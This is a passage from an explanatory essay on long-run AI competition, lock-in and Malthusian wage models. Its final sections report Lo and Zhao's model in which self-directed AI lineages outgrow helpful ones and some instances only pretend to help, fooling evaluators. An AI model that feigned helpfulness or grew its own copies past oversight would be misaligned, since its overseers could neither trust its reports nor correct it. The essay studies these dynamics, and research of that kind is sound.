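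Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things, which Assadi thinks might happen through better evidence or moral reflection. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that reflection would have this effect. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever direction each took. If they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. Similarly, people may agree as much as they do now because they have reflected so little.

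Under the third condition, groups don't need to agree, because defence is easy enough for a group to live as it likes and ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because nobody could sail there. Space might offer similar protection, but the only date Assadi gives is tens of billions of years away, when the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Until defence becomes that strong, a group has to keep up with its rivals and put off pursuing what it values, as Christiano's patient altruists do.

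Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no probabilities of his own. Someone who put each factor at one half would get a probability of at least 12.5 per cent for an evolutionary future, and would need to put each at about one in five to get below 1 per cent. Assadi argues that only someone very confident about at least one of the conditions can dismiss such a future. The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail, and that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first.

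Assadi's argument also leaves out time. Suppose a type with a growth advantage of 1 per cent a year starts with a 10 per cent share. It would need about 680 years to reach 99 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that one of Assadi's conditions arrives, the chance that none arrives in that time is about one in a million. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, it is about a half. We can't tell from his argument which rate is closer to the truth.

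A condition that ends the competition can also lapse. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the Earth's remaining habitable time. When it fell, selection would resume from wherever it had stopped, unless the government had deliberately reversed selection's effects. A temporary government would only delay the problem, which is enough for people who care about the next few centuries but not for those who care about the whole future.

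Rapid technological change can slow selection in the meantime. An institution that does well with one generation of technology may do badly with the next, so no institution keeps its advantage long enough to take over. Assadi thinks this partly explains why competition seems weak today, and expects competition to matter more if technology stops changing. But technological change protects people only from processes slower than itself, and a company can copy a rival's shortcut long before the next technology arrives.

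### When values stop affecting who wins

Competition could also continue without changing anyone's values. If AI systems could build successors with exactly their own goals, a system with almost any goal could follow Christiano's plan of gathering resources first and spending them later. Under this scenario, called value/competition decoupling, no set of values would have a growth advantage over another, at least among values that can be satisfied later.

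*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists four developments that might together stabilise the world's values without any special effort. There would be no major technologies left to invent, people would no longer die of old age, developers could easily give an AGI system any goal and rely on it to keep that goal, and AGI systems would compete equally well whatever their final goals were.

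Error-correcting codes can preserve a file almost perfectly, but a mind's goals may change as it learns. An institution could deal with this by starting fresh copies of the original AI system to judge hard cases, or by taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. The paper argues that this is feasible but says little about whether anyone would do it.

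All of these precautions take time and resources, and a system that doesn't care what its successors want can skip them. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build and controls ten times the resources of the last. If careful builders spend an extra month checking each new generation, careless ones have a growth advantage of about 18 per cent a year and go from 10 per cent of all resources to 99 per cent in 38 years. If the check takes only a day, they need more than a thousand years. So imperfect decoupling can still make selection very slow, provided that checking is quick. Better AI would speed up checking, though each generation would be more complicated to check. The delay would matter most while there were still unclaimed resources for the first arrival to take.

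### Copies that cooperate

Brain emulations might end competition early because they can be so loyal to one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each will accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. The group saves a worker at its most alert, runs a new copy for each short task and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Deleting each copy also keeps the workers' values fixed, since no copy runs long enough for its values to change.

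These groups could then police an agreement. Two governments that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short public messages, and their hosts could regularly reset them to a saved state, so they couldn't pass on military secrets. Shulman argues that if enough groups joined, the result would be a singleton, which he thinks emulations would want to escape Malthusian competition.

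Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, observing that teams and firms share values much more closely than nations do, which suggests that sharing values gets harder at large scales. Copies that keep returning to one saved state also lose what each has learned on the job, and there may be no easy way to merge those lessons into one mind. Property rights and contracts would provide most of the gains more easily, since an emulation can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when it no longer earns enough to support itself. Hanson therefore expected organisations of emulations to be somewhat larger than today's, but far smaller than a civilisation. His point about lost learning is strong for ordinary work but matters less for treaty inspectors, who do a narrow job and are useful because they don't change.

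Even if Shulman is right, competition would have large effects before it ended. He mentions economies that double in perhaps a few weeks. Suppose ordinary emulations double their numbers every four weeks, while a group whose members accept deletion is twice as productive and doubles every two weeks. That group would grow from one in a million to 99 per cent of the population in about two years, if factories could supply the hardware. By the time such groups were strong enough to stop competition, there might be few emulations left that minded being deleted. Shulman warns that selection before the singleton forms could leave a population with "quite inhuman values", and recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully.

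### Whether an early outcome lasts

MacAskill expects some early outcomes to last a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that AGI would probably set off explosive technological progress, and that the relevant inventions would arrive within "just years or decades". An AGI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely, with stored copies of the original to check later versions. Rulers might stop themselves ageing, and they could design new minds to be loyal, so they would not need to watch them. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them.

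He doesn't think this will settle everything. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

MacAskill also argues that a regime doesn't need permanent control at the start. If it can hold power for ten years, it may use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, a regime would have a 48 per cent chance of lasting seven stages, or 1,270 years, and a 17 per cent chance of lasting more than a million years. These spans are so long mainly because each stage is twice the length of the one before. To last forever, the regime would also have to make each stage safer than the previous one.

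In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objected to an earlier version of this argument. He said that even a lasting ruler of Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. He is right about that, but a lock-in of only a thousand years would still cut short most of the slow selection in the earlier examples.

### What a lock-in preserves

A lock-in stops slow selection, but it also preserves the changes competition has already made. In the earlier example, a type starts with 10 per cent of the population and has an advantage of 1 per cent a year. If a lock-in fixes everyone's share after 50 years, the type has only about 15 per cent. With a large enough advantage, it would have almost the whole population by then.

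| Growth advantage | Share after 5 years | Share after 50 years | Share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 10.5 per cent | 15 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 10 per cent a year | 15 per cent | 94 per cent | Nearly all |
| 10 per cent a month | 98 per cent | Nearly all | Nearly all |

These figures apply to a lock-in that leaves everyone with what they have, such as a treaty or a strong defensive advantage. If one party takes all the power, each type ends up with either everything or nothing. A type with 15 per cent of the population might have a 15 per cent chance of ruling if every person were equally likely to win, but people who are good at gaining power have an advantage. MacAskill thinks a future global dictator is more likely than the average person to be sadistic or psychopathic. One such contest could change the world's ruling values more than centuries of slightly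 faster growth would.

Faster economic growth doesn't necessarily change how far a trait spreads before competition ends. In the earlier example, a country goes from 15 per cent of world output to 95. If it then stops all competition, a trait with a tenth of the country's growth advantage will have gone from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent, whether the country's rise took 156 years or seven months. A trait with half the country's advantage will have reached 54 per cent. Faster growth does matter if competition is ended by a treaty, because diplomats don't work faster just because the economy grows faster. Unless AI systems do the negotiating, a treaty might still take ten years, and a trait with an advantage of 10 per cent a month would go from 10 per cent to 99 in less than six years.

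## Economic models of wages when workers can be copied

Wages can fall a long way without any selection on values. As long as a copied mind earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and the added workers lower wages. The speed of the fall depends on how quickly people can build hardware and how much each extra worker lowers the wage.

### How far one willing worker can push the wage

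In Hanson's 1994 example, the wage for contract law fell to about the lowest that any lawyer would accept for her copies. He agreed that most people who would make productive ems would refuse to work for bare subsistence, so entry alone might not push wages that low. Wages would fall further, to the cost of the hardware, only through selection or if lenders sought out people with extreme preferences.

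Copies of one person could try to keep their pay up by agreeing to limit their numbers, much as a software company charges more for a program than a copy costs to make. Hanson expected some families of copies to do this, partly to recover the cost of training. Such an agreement fails if several people can supply the same skill and can't all agree on a limit. Wages would stay up longer in trades where no em is trained, because they must also cover the cost of learning the job. He thought cleaners would be safe for longer than programmers, since early ems would lack good bodies.

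Hanson also warned that delaying the technology could make wages fall more suddenly. Computers would keep getting cheaper while governments held it up, so more copies could start work as soon as it became legal.

The economist Bryan Caplan accepted the core of this argument in his Econlib review of Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He wrote that the Malthusian model has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but that it suits minds that people can copy like software. By "centuries" he meant the industrial era, since the model fits earlier wages better. In a passage Caplan quotes, Hanson adds that talent would stop earning a premium, because the most gifted em is as easy to copy as any other, and that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Hanson assumes there that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised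 to avoid competing.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to humans in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, in which no single power takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, he supposed that cheap substitutes for people arrive quickly, governments regulate them lightly, and property rights are strong. Human labour then earns about what the substitute costs, which may be too little to live on. He compared people to horses, whose labour was worth more when carriages were the best transport and very little once there were cars.

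The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the reading group, expects that smart machines will always raise the value of somebody's work. He predicts that people who are good at working with these machines will become very rich and pay others to be their coaches, therapists and servants. His prediction holds only if rich customers still prefer humans in those jobs once machines can do them.

### Ten doublings

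A standard formula for an economy's output gives a rough speed for the fall. Let K be the stock of factories, machines and roads, L the number of workers, human or artificial, and A the level of technology:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is:

wage = (2/3) × A × (K/L)^(1/3)

If K and A stay fixed, a tenfold fall in the wage needs a thousandfold rise in L, or about ten doublings. That takes ten months if AI hardware, and with it the workforce, doubles every month, and ten years if it doubles every year. Each doubling lowers the wage by about 21 per cent. (In the earlier example, where buyers spent a fixed total on one kind of labour, each doubling halved the pay. The fall is gentler across a whole economy because the extra workers also produce more.)

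The ten doublings apply to all workers, human and AI, so the number of times AI workers must double depends on their starting share. If there is only one AI worker for every thousand people at first, the number of AI workers must grow a millionfold, which takes about twenty doublings. After the first ten, AI workers are about as numerous as people and the wage is down by only 21 per cent, so most of the fall comes in the last ten.

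Capital is unlikely to stay fixed for long, and if it grows, the fall in wages slows or stops. The table shows how long a tenfold fall takes when other capital grows at various rates.

| Growth of other capital | Workforce doubles every month | Workforce doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 years |
| 3 per cent a year | 10 months | 10.4 years |
| Doubles every two years | 10.4 months | 20 years |
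| Doubles every year | 11 months | Never |
| Doubles every month | Never | Never; wages rise |

Extra workers also help capital to grow, because some of what they produce goes into new factories. Suppose people invest a constant fraction of output, capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, and the workforce has long been growing by 2 per cent a year. If the workforce starts to double every year, the wage falls for about a decade and then settles at 31 per cent of its old level. If it doubles every month, the wage settles at about 9 per cent, and most of the fall happens within a year. In both cases the wage stops falling because capital eventually grows as fast as the workforce. This calculation leaves out the resources needed to build the AI workers, and assumes that builders can build factories as fast as investors can pay for them.

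Better technology also supports wages. With capital fixed and the workforce doubling every year, the wage stays level if A rises by 26 per cent a year. That is far faster than any country's productivity has grown for long, but millions of artificial researchers could speed up that growth.

### Wages that follow the price of computers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson let the number of artificial workers respond to the wage instead of fixing that number in advance. As long as computers are too expensive to replace people, human wages rise with output per person. Once machine intelligence becomes profitable, investors keep building it until a worker earns no more than the cost of owning a computer that does the same job. After that, the wage falls as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. At that rate, the wage falls tenfold in between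 six and seven years.

The economy grows much faster in the meantime. With parameter values Hanson considered conservative, its doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The total pay of machine intelligences rises in line with output while the pay of each one halves every two years, so their number must double about every ten months.

In a second version of the model, computers take over jobs one after another, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose that advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way through this order as in one a quarter of the way through. If output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in only four years.

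Human wages rise instead of falling if a small amount of work is reserved for people. Hanson supposed that customers want certain services only from people, so human labour's share of output falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent instead of zero. Wages then grow with the economy, which doubles every 27 months. This gives some support to Cowen's view, but nobody knows whether such preferences would account for 5 per cent of spending or almost none.

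These times are probably too short given Hanson's other assumptions, because he assumed that investors could produce any kind of capital instantly. They could still be too long if computer prices fall faster than he assumed or if AI speeds up research.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined an economy that doubles about every month, mainly because the em population grows so fast. The em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, which allows 12 to 24 doublings. Wages wouldn't necessarily fall tenfold in the first ten months, because factories would be doubling too. In his account, ems stay poor because copying responds quickly to any gap between the wage and the cost of hardware. A year or two is long enough for new copies to enter the market at that speed, but far too short for most of the selection in the earlier examples.

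### Below human subsistence

A wage that covers the cost of running a computer may be too low for a person to live on. Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's 2025 essay on AGI and wages, put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

In an economy of humans only, wages that fall below subsistence recover, because some people die and labour becomes scarcer. But if AGI can do every job, the lower limit on wages is the cost of the energy the AGI uses. Barnett expects this to be below the human limit, because an AGI that never gets tired or distracted would do more work with the same energy. Human subsistence could also become more expensive if owners of farmland can earn more by covering it with computers.

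The gap between the two limits can be wide. Suppose the wage starts at ten times human subsistence, and an AI worker costs a tenth of human subsistence to run. With capital fixed, ten doublings of the workforce bring the wage down to human subsistence. AI workers then still earn ten times their running cost, so their owners have reason to keep making more for another ten doublings, during which people would be unable to live on their wages.

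Economists often answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of wages, so a person might gain from trading with AGI and still not earn enough to buy food.

Barnett expects wages to fall in the long run as workers and capital multiply but land and energy don't, though this fall can be slow. If land earns 10 per cent of all income and technology stays the same, wages fall tenfold only after workers and capital have each grown ten-billion-fold, or doubled about 33 times. If workers and capital doubled every year, productivity growth of about 7 per cent a year would offset the effect on wages. Barnett expects innovation to hold wages up for a time but argues, as Hanson does in discussing the dream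 time, that such productivity growth can't continue for ever.

His probabilities don't fit that argument well. Half of the risk he sees in the century to 2125 falls in the first 20 years, when he expects innovation to be strongest. The near-term risk has to come from the other bottleneck he describes, in which AGI multiplies faster than the factories and railways it needs. He notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge undertaking. But he says AGI could help to build infrastructure faster, and he doesn't estimate how much. The one-in-three figure is a personal guess and doesn't come from his equations.

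### Whether AI must lower wages at all

A machine's effect on wages depends on how closely it can replace a person and on whether anything else runs short. Counting AI as extra labour may seem wrong, since machines have raised wages for two centuries, but the label doesn't change the effect. Economists still count power looms as capital, even though the looms replaced weavers.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation could raise or lower wages. In almost any model, it raises output but reduces the share that goes to workers, and wages depend on both. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, adding robots is like adding people. Doubling a country's population doesn't lower wages if its factories and tools double too, and robots likewise don't lower wages if capital keeps up and natural resources aren't scarce. If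 robots and people differ enough that each makes the other more productive, human wages rise.

Trammell argues that wages will reliably fall only if robots are very close substitutes for human workers and resources are scarce enough that each additional worker adds less than the last. He doubts that scarcity is a strong force today, because only a small share of output goes to the owners of natural resources. But he adds that wages could fall without scarcity if machines working alone improve much faster than the tools people use, because investors will then move their money into those machines and leave human workers with little equipment. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for a fall were almost exactly the ones he had set out himself. Barnett thinks they will probably hold in the end, while Trammell takes no position in his post on how likely they are.

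In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers wages only if AI is a close enough substitute for people. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly employers switch between people and AI when their relative price changes, must be above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. If capital earns a third of income, the threshold is three, which is higher than existing estimates. Labour's share of income falls at any elasticity above one, so workers could be paid more while receiving a smaller share of output. A copied mind that does everything a person does has an infinite elasticity, so estimates from today's AI can't rule out a later fall in wages.

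Historical evidence suggests that partial automation can raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's falling share of output accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They find that labour's share is still above the wage-maximising level in all twelve rich countries they studied, which implies that further automation should raise pay. But in their theory, the wage-maximising share depends on capital per worker. If AI multiplies the number of workers faster than capital grows, capital per worker falls and their estimate no longer applies.

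### A race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh modelled the years before full automation. They divided work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more of the tasks, and people do the rest.

Labour stays scarce and well paid as long as the automated share of tasks is below K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. Above that threshold, there is not enough human-only work to employ everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. Building more capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment or automation moves faster.

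In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent as the automated share rises from 83 to 91 per cent. If machines took over another 2 per cent of all tasks each year, that fall would take about four years.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. They took the dates in two of them from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 expected AGI within 5 to 20 years.

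| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2 per cent a year for ever |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

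The last scenario matters most for a Malthusian argument because its wage collapse is temporary. Capital catches up after the burst of automation, labour becomes scarce again, and wages start to grow. The first few years look like the aggressive scenario.

When some tasks always remain for people, wages in the model's simulations eventually collapse if machines take over more than 18 per cent of the tasks people still do each year. Below that rate wages keep growing, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. The threshold is this high because Korinek and Suh assumed very productive capital, which earns 50 per cent a year before wear and tear once labour is no longer scarce. With less productive capital, slower automation would be enough to lower wages.

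Scarce resources can eventually make wages fall even in the mildest scenario. When Korinek and Suh assigned 10 per cent of output to a fixed resource such as minerals in the business-as-usual case, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25. But if machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh didn't model the two effects together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

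They also considered a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government can let automation run freely until year 14. If it then holds automation back, wages grow exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all of its potential output.

Trammell objects to the level at which wages settle in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Korinek and Suh start from a formula that fits today's economy and change it until capital can fully replace labour, but different ways of making that change give very different wages. The simulations are therefore better evidence about when wages might start to fall than about whether people could live on them afterwards. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that labour income need not vanish even as the last human tasks disappear, if AI makes the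 remaining work productive enough or capital grows fast enough.

Physical work could delay the point at which labour's share of income reaches zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named partly after the observation that many physical skills are harder for machines than reasoning. In the paper's example, labour's share is about half once machines do all the mental work and reaches zero by year 100, assuming that computing power grows by about 20 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach the same total within 29 years, but robots would also have to be able to do the physical work by then for labour's share to reach zero.

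### Gradual and sudden displacement

Wages and jobs needn't disappear at the same pace. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines how AI changes firms. It separates competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how well workers function together as a firm grows. Firms in the model can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price, so entry is immediate.

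They illustrated the model with an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. When AI that matches the average person arrives, pay falls from 4.15 units to 2.90 for coders and writers, and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators. Employment figures alone would not show this drop, because everyone keeps a job.

If AI then gets better at tasks, a firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its specialists. In the example, the number of specialists in such a firm falls smoothly from about 4.6 to zero as the AI's task score rises from 3 to 3.3. But if a firm employs only people, the change can be abrupt. All-human firms are unaffected as the AI's coordination score rises from 0.80 until it reaches about 0.85. At that point all-AI firms become cheaper, and the number of specialists employed drops from twelve to zero.

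Both paths are measured in AI capability, not years. On the gradual path, if AI moved from 3 to 3.3 in a month, every specialist in the firm would be out of work by the end of that month. If coordination improved by 0.01 a year, people in human firms would have five years before the sudden drop. Even then, real customers would take time to change suppliers, a delay the model doesn't include.

AI agents seem to coordinate poorly at present. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team increases output by only 40 to 60 per cent. They also cite studies finding that junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 8 to 19 per cent, while chatbots have had minimal effect on overall earnings. Much of this evidence predates the widespread use of AI agents.

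### Wages and the income of owners

A collapse in wages doesn't make everyone poor, because someone still owns the output. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) treats humans and machines as two populations that consume resources, do work, and multiply when they have enough. Both populations draw on the same fixed supply of something they need, such as land or energy.

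The outcome depends on who owns that supply. If humans own all of it, machines receive only what they need to keep running, and humans collect their own wages plus all the rent. If the machines are productive enough, more humans can then live than could without them. If machines own everything, the economy can run without human customers, producing only for machines.

Korinek proved that as machines become ever more productive, human wages and population shrink towards zero unless humans keep all the property, the resources humans live on are useless to machines, or machines need something that only human labour can make. He gave no growth rates, so the result doesn't show when this would happen. Wages could fall as fast as hardware can be built, but population changes over generations, so for the first few decades the practical question would be what other income people had.

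Hanson's growth model gives an idea of the amounts for a person who earns $50,000 a year in wages and $1,000 from investments. Once machines can replace her, her wage halves every two years, while her investment income doubles every 18 months if she keeps the same fraction of the world's capital. Her total income falls to about $18,000 after four and a half years, then recovers and passes its old level before the end of the ninth year. But to keep that fraction she has to keep reinvesting as much as other owners do, and in the worst years she may need that money for rent and food. A person with no investments would have nothing to offset the fall in wages.

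In 1994 Hanson advised people to buy shares and property before ems arrive, and even to sell part of their future wages to pay for them. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for governments to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, with limits on selling it early. Both plans depend on acting in time. Investors will pay little for a share of someone's future wages once they expect wages to halve every two years.

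## Evolutionary models that calculate the speed of selection

Whether people can live on investments after wages collapse depends partly on their patience, because impatient owners spend what they would need to reinvest. Economists have used natural selection to predict how patient people are. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. In the model's end state, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants, and people save as if later generations mattered as much as their own.

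Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, points out that rich Western countries save far less than this. Hansson and Stuart estimated the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people mark down future benefits, from European population growth since 1500. Collins found that their upper estimate makes sense only if preferences can evolve within a few centuries. But in the roughly 20 generations from 1500 to 1990, a type that starts with half the population and has a 1 per cent advantage per generation reaches only 55 per cent. With a 10 per cent advantage, it reaches 88 per cent.

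Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), assumed that preferences evolve slowly. A daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so he counted a benefit that reaches the daughter a generation later as half the same benefit to the mother now. With a generation length of 28.9 years, this gives a discount rate of 2.4 per cent a year, which he thought close to real interest rates. He assumed that preferences had already reached this point, so he didn't calculate how long they took to get there. Robson and Szentes, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (2008), showed that his prediction of interest rates near 2 per cent doesn't follow from his analysis.

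Rogers's formula has an odd implication for minds that copy themselves:

discount rate = ln(2)/(generation length) + population growth rate

The first term comes from the half-shared genes, so it is zero for exact copies. For this reason, Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, expected reproduction without sex to produce "very patient" descendants. This prediction should hold if the population is stable. If copies double every month, the second term alone halves the value of a benefit for each month it is delayed, because a copy made today will have become two a month later. The formula gives the discount rate that selection favours, but not how long selection takes to reach it.

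### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) applies the same kind of reasoning to an automated economy. Each machine copies itself before it makes anything for people, and its software sets the number of copies. In an efficient economy, a machine makes one copy, which replaces it, and the rest of its output goes to consumers. Occasionally, an error in copying the software produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy.

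If buyers can read the software, they pay little for faulty machines that make too many copies of themselves, so firms give those machines less electricity and they die out. But if buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine made, they can't distinguish a small excess from a measurement error. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the noise, some faulty machine will spread. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing, even though people still control the electricity.

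The proof tests only whether a faulty machine leaves more than one surviving copy per generation. Ely and Szentes say that the speed at which such machines spread is difficult to characterise, but their model gives an estimate for the case in which buyers destroy every machine with an abnormal reading. The number of faulty machines then multiplies each generation by:

copies made × chance that the reading looks normal

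The table shows how long the fastest-spreading fault takes to go from one machine in a million to one in a hundred, if a machine can make at most 1.2 copies and small measurement errors are more common than large ones (a triangular distribution).

| Largest measurement error | Growth advantage per generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement at all | 20 per cent | 51 |
| 0.1 of a copy | 0.5 per cent | about 1,900 |
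| 0.01 of a copy | 0.005 per cent | about 184,000 |

Making the measurement ten times as accurate slows the spread a hundredfold. If a machine generation lasts a year, measurement to within a hundredth of a copy would delay the catastrophe for longer than any plausible period of competition. Real buyers would probably be less strict, so the fault would probably spread faster.

### When selection favours helpful AI

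Hendrycks argued that selection would favour selfish AI systems. In their coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao show that it can also favour helpful ones, and they calculate how long selection takes. Their population consists of AI instances, each defined as the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that share an inherited policy form a lineage, such as a family of models from one developer, and usually share model weights and infrastructure too. In each generation, an instance either uses a fraction c of its resources to do something useful for people or uses all of them to make more instances. Lo and Zhao call the first choice aligned and the second self-directed.

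In any generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared weights or a loss of power. Instances then survive only if someone restores them, and people prefer to restore the ones that have helped. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times, but the first failure wipes it out unless it can restore itself. A lineage that always helps survives failures but grows more slowly. If people can tell perfectly which instances have helped, and lineages can't restore themselves, a lineage whose instances help a fraction f of the time has this growth rate per generation:

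growth rate = p·ln(f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − c·f) + a constant

This is highest when f equals p/c, or when f equals 1 if p/c is greater than 1. For example, with a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, selection favours a lineage that helps half the time.

The favoured share falls as AI becomes more self-reliant. If the chance of failure is 2 per cent and helping carries a 10 per cent penalty, selection favours no help once a lineage can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can. Even when selection favours some help, it may not be enough. In the model, the human population eventually declines if the aligned share stays below a required level and AI can grow without people. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of parameters from illustrative ranges, and only 2.4 per cent of the sets gave enough alignment. The figure rose to 36 per cent when people also rewarded helpful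 instances in normal times. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen and aren't probabilities of survival.

### How long the adjustment takes

Most of these results assume that the AI population is always at its favoured mix. An appendix asks how long it takes to get there. If the favoured lineage starts at a fraction z₀ of a rival's size, then:

expected generations to catch up ≥ ln(1/z₀) / growth advantage

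Selection can remove extreme behaviour in hundreds of generations, but it makes fine adjustments very slowly. If the favoured lineage helps half the time, its growth advantage over a lineage that always helps is about 1.7 per cent a generation. Starting at a thousandth of the other lineage's size, it needs at least 410 generations on average to catch up. Its advantage over a lineage that helps 60 per cent of the time is less than 0.1 per cent, so from the same starting ratio it needs at least 7,400 generations on average.

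Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when human control ends. For 40 AI generations, people cut the reproduction of self-directed instances by 30 per cent and gave extra resources mainly to aligned ones, then stopped doing both. Over the next 50 AI generations, which is one human generation in this example, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 in all three cases studied. Selection would eventually take it to 0.48, 0.38 or 0.20. The median time to get within 0.05 of the final value ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. The lowest final value is below the one third that humans need in this example, but someone who observed only the first few decades would see a mostly aligned population.

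Selection appears much faster in another of the paper's calculations. If people restore helpful and unhelpful instances equally and helping carries a 5 per cent disadvantage, the ratio of a fully aligned lineage to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 generations. The self-directed lineage keeps its full 5 per cent advantage throughout this calculation, whereas in the simulation the advantage fades as the population nears its favoured mix. Even so, a fully aligned lineage that starts with 99 per cent of the population still has 88 per cent after 50 generations, and takes about 180 generations to fall to 1 per cent.

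The speed of control depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, pretending convincingly to help uses 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one ordinary instance in ten. If evaluators cut the reproduction of instances they judge self-directed by 30 per cent, genuinely helpful instances go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent against openly self-directed ones in about 51 generations. They need about 344 generations against instances that only appear helpful. If the cut is 90 per cent, instances that only appear helpful would take over in about 250 generations, because the evaluators' mistakes now do so much harm to genuinely helpful ones.

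Lo and Zhao call the assumption of instant adjustment a "time-scale approximation". It matters most in their simulations of humans and AI changing together. A larger human population can restore more instances, which favours more alignment, which helps the human population grow. The same loop can run in reverse. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs, alignment passed the level humans need within ten human generations. But the AI population in those runs jumps to its favoured mix at the start of every human generation. In the simulation of the end of control, which used different parameters, that adjustment took at least 12 human generations.

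The model also includes selection among people. Those who check how AI behaves reproduce less, so they may die out even though everyone benefits from the checking. If checking reduced their growth by 1 per cent per generation, they would take about 23,000 years to fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, but people could stop checking much sooner by copying neighbours who don't check.

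### What counts as an AI generation

Lo and Zhao define an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. At that rate, 600 generations would take 150 to 600 years, and 2,200 would take 550 to 2,200 years.

| Length of one AI generation | 600 generations | 2,200 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 600 years | 2,200 years |
| Six months | 300 years | 1,100 years |
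| Three months | 150 years | 550 years |
| One week | 12 years | 42 years |
| One day | 1.6 years | 6 years |

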